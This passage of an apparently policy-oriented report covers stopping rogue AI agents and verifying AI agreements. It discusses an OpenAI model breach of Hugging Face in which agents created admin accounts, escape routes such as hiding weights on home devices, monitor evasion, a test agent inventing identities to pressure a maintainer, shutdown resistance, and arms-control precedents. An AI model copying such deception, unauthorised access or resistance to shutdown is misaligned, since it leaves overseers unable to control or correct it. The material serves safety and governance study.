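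The change in the default may matter more than the speed. On 27 June, the people on call understood quite well what was happening and saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, both doubt and an accurate alert lead to a pause. The word "serious" is the weak point, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack computers, and staff who receive an alert about such an attack may decide that the test is going as planned.

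If each step takes the full half hour, an agent could keep working for about an hour after a monitor notices it. The agents in the Hugging Face campaign took 17,613 recorded actions in about four and a half days, an average of roughly 160 an hour. A pause after an hour would have allowed a good deal of misbehavior but come long before the agents spread across Hugging Face's systems. An hour might be too long for an agent that runs cranes or makes payments.

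OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length in notes to each other. But a page would have helped only if people had acted on it, and judging by their past behavior, they might have let the test continue. OpenAI is working on tools to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It is also working on a way to halt every test of a given type across the company, whereas in July it had to search for the remaining copies.

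Companies that use agents can also buy systems to stop them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, whereas some business platforms offer only an all-or-nothing choice. The MuleSoft system blocks the credentials an agent needs, so it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It could fail if agents make their own credentials, as the Hugging Face agents did. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

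Developers can also hold back a model voluntarily. The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for taking a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards, and for writing candidly about the incident. A company that does this can also decide when to bring the model back.

Outsiders have a limited view of how well these procedures work. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that monitors can miss harmful behaviour and flag legitimate work. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Developers have since fixed some of them. METR's findings suggest that a company's own account of its monitoring is a poor substitute for having outsiders try to evade it.

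OpenAI also brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine how its models behaved in the Hugging Face incident, and both were to publish their findings independently. In each case the company agreed to let the researchers in. An international agreement could require companies to grant this access and to give inspectors the original logs and alerts along with the company's summary of them. Inspectors could then check whether staff really paused an agent within 30 minutes and how many alerts staff dismissed.

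## Studies of emergency shutdown across borders

Even on its own computers, OpenAI took ten days to finish shutting down the model family behind the Hugging Face breach. A system that had spread to several countries would be much harder to stop. Researchers who have studied the options in detail are less confident than President Trump, who, according to Axios, suggested in September 2026 that there would always be something to stop AI systems.

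### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research institute RAND, examines a worst case in which an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only methods that could work worldwide and that the United States could use quickly and alone.

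The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronics. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, and large data centres may shield their chips especially well. The power grid is more exposed, but hospitals also depend on it.

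A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Hitting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover first. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

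Shutting down the internet would not destroy the AI, but it might keep copies from spreading or working together. Vermeer considers three targets.

| Target | What the United States would have to do | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Control nearly all of the largest network providers at once, most of them probably abroad | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
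| The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Take over the 12 organisations that run its root servers, 9 of them American | Use numerical addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Disconnect the busiest of more than 1,000 exchange points and key groups of cables | Use satellites, private links and connections within countries |

The domain name system may be the easiest target, because the three foreign operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many servers keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI might also manage without domain names, which exist mainly for human convenience. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 most important exchange points, along with key cables, would probably disrupt most traffic without ending it. Any of these measures that worked would also disrupt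 banks, traffic control and emergency services, and people would then have to find the remaining copies of the AI without the internet.

The third option is to use other AI systems. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, and they would do less damage, but they are still highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, but giving it the same freedom might turn it into a second rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices.

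None of the three options is reliable, and Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most. But he deliberately left out options that would need long negotiations with other countries. His paper is therefore good evidence that the United States could not count on stopping such a system alone, but much weaker evidence about what several governments could do with a plan agreed in advance. He recommends making such plans before a crisis.

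### Cutting the power

If officials know where a system is running, Vermeer suggests that they could cut power to that data centre or region instead. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also struggle to find the right machines. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

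Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The title refers to superintelligences created in the United States, which points to a weakness of any purely national switch. Suppose that ports in 12 countries run Bollard, the agent from the earlier example, and each government has a 90% chance of getting the copies in its country switched off within a day. If the chances are independent, there is only a 28% chance that all 12 succeed. Stopping the copies in 11 countries would be nearly as good if the problem were an ordinary fault,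 but an agent that can copy itself could spread again from the twelfth.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed a framework for matching the response to the type of failure. It first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. A response plan is useful only in the first group, so work must be done beforehand to make fewer failures irreversible.

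Where recovery is possible, the framework distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately works against people, from accidental loss of control. Accidental loss of control can result from slowly growing dependence, from groups of agents reacting to each other too fast for anyone to step in, or from agents competing for electricity or money until it runs short.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading after steep falls, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A port could install a device that suspends Quay's bookings if they rise tenfold within a minute. If the device fails, it should leave Quay disconnected.

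The framework has three classes of severity. An adversary adapts, so officials would respond to it in escalating steps, each requiring more senior approval than the last. They would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was over.

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using AI against it |
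| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks, limits on computing | Closing networks, denying computing power, a joint international response |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Shutdowns in many countries at once, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

A measure should be used only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. At Class 2, this means a danger great enough to justify interrupting medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people.

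In Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident, an agent in a data centre spreads malicious software, and staff detect it, end the run and move later tests somewhere more secure. The Hugging Face breach two months later resembled this example. He expects a sharp jump from incidents in one data centre to incidents in many, with few in between. If he is right, there is a strong case for holding a system back before anyone distributes it, because the developer can still stop it without closing networks that other people need.

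An adversarial AI might return after being contained. It might have hidden pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when governments relax their restrictions. Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunter/killer AI at this later stage, because the hunter/killer AI could not cut off power, networks or computing quickly enough to contain the system initially. The surest remedy would be to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had been close to existential.

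The scheme depends on recognising which kind of failure has happened. Officials who mistake an adversary for an accident may reset the circuit breaker and give the adversary another chance, while the opposite mistake may lead them to shut down far more than they need to. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to other researchers. He also says that one of the framework's most significant limitations is that it does not discuss international coordination.

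### An attack without a known attacker

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise on this problem. A total of 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

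Participants' advice in the first half depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

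Participants in every run thought the government had little ability to shut down the affected machines selectively. It would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and operate those machines. Participants in every run also wanted a back channel for discussing rogue AI with China, set up before any crisis.

Attribution was also slow in the real Hugging Face breach, and depended on OpenAI coming forward. A monitoring agreement could speed up attribution if it required developers to keep logs and governments to answer urgent questions about declared agents. It would help less with an undeclared agent, and a government that suspected an attack might not believe its rival's logs.

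Exercises like this are good at revealing missing plans and conflicting responses. They provide no evidence about how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote the attack into the scenario. Four runs with mostly analysts are also a poor basis for predicting what a real president would do, and real officials might never get the clear answer that participants received in the second half. The finding about attribution is more reliable than most, since the responses would conflict regardless of who took part.

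The studies by Vermeer and Gruetzemacher have a similar limit because their conclusions depend heavily on how capable the AI is assumed to be. An attack on the root servers might stop an agent that relied on domain names but would hardly affect a more capable one.

### When a warning becomes an emergency

Someone also has to decide when an incident is serious enough to justify these measures. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for this decision and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers, and that developers write and rehearse escalation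 procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. Their work for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven warning signs:

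- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its operators did not intend
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

The scale by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues runs from Level 0, with no signs anywhere, to Level 5, where control has broken down and harm is widespread. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research, and at Level 2 they appear occasionally in real use. The scale also marks a point beyond which people cannot restore a system to safety without destructive measures. The researchers caution that by Level 4 such systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond.

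In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. The incident that most worried the think tank occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The think tank identified deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources as warning signs in this case.

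Yet its own scale lists two or more signs in the same system as a mark of Level 3, and three or more in a single case as a mark of Level 4. The text doesn't make clear how many of a level's marks an incident needs, so Level 2 may be defensible. But if a treaty required a shutdown at Level 3, the developer's government and its rivals would probably read the scale differently. Negotiators would need to settle such questions in advance, preferably by applying the scale to past incidents.

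### Resilience as an alternative to delay

Gruetzemacher argues that governments can reduce the danger by building resilience instead of slowing AI development, which he considers much harder politically. One aim is to keep recovery possible. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received coded permission from equipment under human control, and power stations could have physical switches that no hacker could bypass. The other aim is to make emergency measures survivable by securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI considering a takeover would have less reason to expect success.

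This approach assumes that even a superintelligent system has limits. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that computation, information theory and physics would impose them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and do not propose restricting the pace of progress. Resilience could also protect people from systems that no inspector knew about. A forum commentary, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence would also work against criminals and hostile states using one, and against open-source systems.

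The claim that resilience is politically easy is less convincing. Gruetzemacher says food is probably the easiest place to start making shutdowns survivable, yet he reports that no state has acted on research on feeding people after a catastrophe. He also concedes that many measures may do little unless most of the world adopts them, which would require much the same cooperation as a monitoring agreement.

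A more basic objection is that some failures, such as the "strict" loss of control described by Stix and colleagues, may allow no recovery. Gruetzemacher accepts that such cases are possible and hopes to make them recoverable by closing off the routes to them one at a time. This would work only if experts identified every important route before an AI used it. A hold on deployment keeps the system where its developer can still stop it, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of routes. But someone has to know that the system exists, so a hold offers little protection against a secret project. Resilience might still help in that case.

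An agreement could also use the hold to build some resilience, as the testers did when they made the ports prepare to work without Quay.

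## What arms control inspections achieved and missed

A hold on deployment does nothing about a system its developer keeps secret. Governments have had the same problem with hidden weapons since at least the 1920s, and some eventually let rivals inspect their factories and bases. Baker (2023) reviewed more than 50 years of nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. In each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, the strongest system of checks in wide use had no known major failure, while the weaker systems that came before had several.

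### Counting plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members never to make them. Those members may still run nuclear power stations, which use much of the same material and equipment as a weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore check whether a state's uranium and plutonium are where it says they are.

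Nuclear inspectors work much like warehouse auditors. Each state declares its nuclear facilities and reports how much material they hold, receive and ship. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show tampering.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 150 kg left. If inspectors find only 145 kg, they record the other 5 kg as material unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off, since no large plant can exactly measure everything that passes through it. A 1% error on the 800 kg would be 8 kg.

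The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in the process. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Baker notes that critics think a bomb needs between an eighth and a half as much, which for plutonium would mean 1 to 4 kg.

An alarm also has to come early enough for other governments to act on it. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready.

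| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

Timely detection means that inspectors should discover missing nuclear material before it can be made into a weapon. In practice, they visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Even with monthly visits, they could discover missing plutonium metal about three weeks too late. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed its detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

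Inspectors can detect missing material without measuring every container closely. If a state has emptied 10 of 100 containers, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one. The agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. To catch a state that takes a little from every container, inspectors also measure a random sample very precisely.

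As of 2023, no state was known to have tried to remove a significant quantity from a facility under these checks, and none had acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the treaty. North Korea built them after leaving. The agency's early inspections there had shown that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but years of diplomacy failed to stop the programme.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

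States that wanted nuclear weapons mostly built secret facilities instead of diverting the nuclear material they had declared to inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons, with some of the work done in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting.

Inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme because their job was to check what Iraq had declared. Baker attributes this limit to the negotiators of the original inspection agreements, who expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants. The negotiators also thought few countries could build the whole chain of plants without help, and they regarded a right to search anywhere as politically unacceptable. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities while inspectors were checking the declared ones.

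The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to disclose all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and gave inspectors much wider powers there than they had in other countries. A special commission, UNSCOM, covered chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA covered the nuclear programme. In 1996 the Council added checks on imports and exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

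Inspections in Iraq worked by one measure. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, although it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But most of the biological programme stayed hidden for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. After that, the lack of evidence did not reassure American intelligence agencies, because they knew how well Iraq could hide its programmes.

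An AI developer caught running a secret project might find it just as hard to prove that it had stopped. Inspectors could watch it delete an agent's weights from every server it had declared, but they couldn't show that nobody had kept a copy.

### The Additional Protocol

Governments responded to Iraq by agreeing in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, a set of extra inspection rights that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere in the country. By wiping a cloth over a surface, they may pick up uranium particles that a clean-up crew missed. At three suspected sites in Iran, inspectors found processed uranium that the government struggled to explain.

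Baker knew of no state that had tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the Additional Protocol. But the protocol has rarely been tested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. Many states have never accepted it. Of the 132 that had accepted it by 2021, the IAEA was still working out whether 60 had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

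Inspectors usually learn where to look from national intelligence agencies, but they add credibility, because a suspected state can easily dismiss an accusation from a rival's spies. Even false declarations help inspectors, since a government that has to lie in detail may contradict itself. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed a different purpose. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor, but only several years after Israel had bombed the site.

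An agency that checked AI systems would probably depend on tips as well, at least for undeclared agents.

The IAEA also can't halt a programme. It reports serious cases to the Security Council, and governments decide what to do. The nuclear record is therefore much better evidence that inspectors can detect violations than that detection leads to delay. There has probably been some delay, though. Baker thinks that the 1994 agreement with North Korea and the 2015 agreement with Iran slowed those countries' programmes while the parties complied. The Iran agreement also came closer than most to the hold that the AI proposals describe, because Iran needed Security Council approval to buy many kinds of nuclear-related equipment.

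### Foreign monitors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on missiles in 1972. The Soviet government refused on-site inspections because it feared spying, so each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means. These were good enough for missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to see from above.

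The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. These missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night, so satellite monitoring was not enough to verify the ban. The two governments therefore exchanged lists of every missile and its location, and each sent inspectors to check the other's list. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

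They also posted monitors outside a few missile factories, with teams of 30 people living nearby. The monitors never went inside. They watched the fence, measured anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, and X-rayed it if they still weren't sure.

START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles. It required both sides to make each type of missile look distinct, to open roofs so that satellites could see some weapons, and to share data from test flights. Inspectors used basic methods, such as counting and tape measures. Under New START, which replaced it in 2011, they counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the design. New START dropped the resident monitors because they had been expensive and not very useful.

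Under all three treaties, inspectors went only to declared sites, as they once had in Iraq, but here both governments also had large intelligence services looking for anything undeclared. Baker found only one allegation of serious secret cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile, and it later withdrew from the treaty. On-site inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, well before the accusation.

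START I also allowed either side to suspend almost all the checks in a crisis so that it could disperse its nuclear forces. Military planners had good reasons for wanting this, and they would probably want something similar for military AI. But other governments would most need information in a crisis such as a suspected loss of control over an AI system.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after inspections stopped.

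Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. That period ended in August. In November, Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, wrote that New START's expiry had left the two countries without any binding limits on their nuclear arsenals. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. But according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has little reason to accept a limit because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on little.

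The same three governments would matter a great deal to any agreement on AI. New START shows that an inspection system can stop when relations get bad enough, even if it has decades of practice behind it and uses methods that both sides accept.

### Limits on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the vibrations that reached its seismic stations. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried vibrations better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, but many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high.

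In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The treaty took effect two years later with rules for measuring the larger tests on site. It took 16 years to settle how to check a single well-defined physical quantity. No one has defined an AI agent's willingness to be shut down as firmly. In the experiments described earlier, how often one DeepSeek model resisted shutdown depended heavily on the test used.

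The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never taken effect because some of the countries that must ratify it have not. Its monitoring network is operating anyway, with about 300 stations that detect explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, and verification costs roughly $100 million a year. Governments that can't yet agree on limits for AI might similarly be able to set up part of a monitoring system first.

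### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the best-known precedent for the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft. Members declare their chemical weapons and the relevant parts of their chemical industry to an organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors check the declarations. By July 2023, the inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

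Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but its declaration was incomplete and chemical attacks continued. Negotiators designed the challenge inspection for cases like this. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's council can block it. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. The organisation sent special missions to Syria instead.

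This reluctance has several plausible explanations. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how its spies learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and helped to clear the country it accused. That country may also demand an inspection in return. A challenge also looks more hostile with each year that passes without one.

Treaties differ a good deal in who has to agree before inspectors can go to an undeclared site.

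| Agreement | Who decides | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | The IAEA | Repeated, including three sites in Iran |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member, unless three-quarters of the council objects | None in the first 25 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | At least 30 of 51 council members | None, as the treaty is not in force |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China together | None, as it is only a draft |

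The IAEA uses its power fairly often, probably because its own staff ask for access as part of their work, so a visit need not be a public accusation by a rival. An AI agreement could copy this by letting its inspectors visit a certain number of undeclared sites each year without stating a suspicion.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, went on to build an enormous secret weapons programme. Russia's president admitted this in 1992. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets from its biological defence work and its drug companies. The talks collapsed that year.

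Biological weapons are in some ways a closer match for AI agents than plutonium is. A biological weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory. A few cells can also grow into a large stock, much as one copy of a model can become thousands.

### When openness is dangerous

Both American objections to that protocol fit a general argument by Coe and Vaynman about why arms control is rare. A state will sign an agreement only if it can see enough of its rival's activities to catch cheating. But the rival will refuse if inspections also reveal secrets that could help someone attack it. Sometimes no amount of openness satisfies both states.

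Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers. For simplicity, it values future gains the same as present ones. A state that secretly tries to build a new weapon has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. Success is worth 150 to the state and each attempt costs 1, so an attempt has an expected value of 0.1 × 150 − 1 = 14. If its rival finds out, the state loses the benefits of the agreement, which are worth 20.

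If the weapon works, the rival always finds out, because the state uses it to demand concessions. Otherwise, the rival finds out only if monitoring detects the attempt, which happens with probability *d*. The expected loss is therefore 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*), which reaches 14 only if *d* is at least 67%. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 12%, the state has more to gain from cheating, and *d* has to be at least 83%. A technology that lets cheats succeed quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

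Suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch 67% of attempts would also show the rival where to aim its missiles. If attacking with that knowledge were worth more to the rival than keeping the agreement, the state would be foolish to let the inspectors in. Less thorough inspections would be safe, but they would not deter cheating. But if inspections revealed only cheating, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

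Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in different periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. They never managed to limit aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so only inspections would have worked, and Britain refused them because they would have revealed how badly its forces were supplied. In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere in the Soviet missile industry at any time, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. Stationing monitors outside the factory gates gave both sides enough information with much less risk.

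In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons.

AI companies keep some of their most valuable secrets in the machines that inspectors would want to examine. This favours inspections that answer a narrow question. The X-ray scanner at a missile factory was meant to show whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Similarly, testers could record whether an agent stopped when told to, while its weights stayed on the developer's servers. A company would find this much easier to accept than handing over the model, but the testers would see only the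 agent's behaviour.

A neutral inspectorate could help if both sides trusted it. After UNSCOM, a government might reasonably suspect that an inspection team included spies. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information useful for bombing them. An AI agreement would probably make the same compromise, and would therefore reveal little about the agents that armies use.

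### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Baker argues for using the nuclear precedents because the largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, as a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors can count both. Chips are easier to monitor in some ways. Their production is more concentrated than that of uranium, and each chip is a separate object that is either present or missing, so measurement error is much less of a problem than in a plutonium plant.

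Random checks would work well against large diversions of chips, but inspectors would have to check many more chips to catch small ones. If a company had secretly moved 1,000 out of 10,000 declared chips, an inspector who looked for 22 of them at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had moved only 17, the inspector would have to look for nearly 1,300 to have the same chance. Seventeen H100s are enough to exceed the limit for undeclared clusters in the MIRI draft. Setting a smaller "significant quantity" of chips therefore means paying for more inspection.

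Baker is only cautiously optimistic, even about chips. Engineers would first have to develop ways of checking them that were affordable and protected companies' secrets. If they did, Baker estimates that inspecting data centres would cost roughly what states already accept for inspecting nuclear material, or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, which is tiny compared with the AI industry's spending.

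Private ownership does not rule out inspections, since nuclear inspectors have long visited commercial power plants. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was under negotiation, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this concern by offering to open their own commercial plants to inspectors. The leading AI countries could make a similar offer to countries that are trying to catch up. However, inspectors can count a power station's fuel without threatening its sales of electricity. Inspections could put an AI company's business at greater risk, because the company sells access to the model itself and the model could leak.

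### Where it breaks down

Timely detection of stolen nuclear material depends on the days or months it takes to use the material in a bomb. Stolen model weights can be put to use much sooner. At 16-bit precision, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, could copy it in about two minutes. An agent can start work on a new server almost as soon as the copy is complete, so no schedule of inspections could be frequent enough. An agreement would have to rely on security that prevents the weights from being copied.

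Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains in the store. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so every entry in the inspectors' records is still correct. There is also no obvious equivalent of the uranium particles that inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

The findings of AI inspections could also go out of date faster than those of arms inspections. A battleship took years to build, and a missile kept the same dimensions from one year to the next, but a developer can change an agent in an afternoon. Cost would also give less reason to comply. When the United States and Russia signed a treaty in 2002 with no checks of its own, American intelligence agencies expected Russia to comply largely because nuclear arsenals are expensive to maintain, whereas storing a dangerous model costs almost nothing.

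The most serious criticism concerns what inspectors measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear checks depend on physical measurements, which trained experts can confirm against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are examining models' internal workings, but this has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous whoever holds it, but a thousand chips may be running a dangerous agent or recommending films, and inspectors cannot tell which by counting them.

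Baker might not disagree, because that study covers only training on large numbers of chips. Baker also accepts that checks on chips can't address every important risk from AI, and that AI inspectors may have to examine software, for which nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma in which states want to limit military uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones. This is especially awkward with agents, because their ability to work alone for days makes them both useful and hard to supervise.

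The precedents are therefore stronger for inspecting big data centres than for monitoring small companies that adapt open-weight models. States have shown that they can declare large facilities, let foreigners count what is inside and catch a rival that moves a lot of it, provided that both sides want the arrangement to last. A data centre inspectorate would apply methods that worked for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention is a more relevant, and discouraging, precedent for small companies such as the makers of the port agent Bollard, who adapted an open-weight model.

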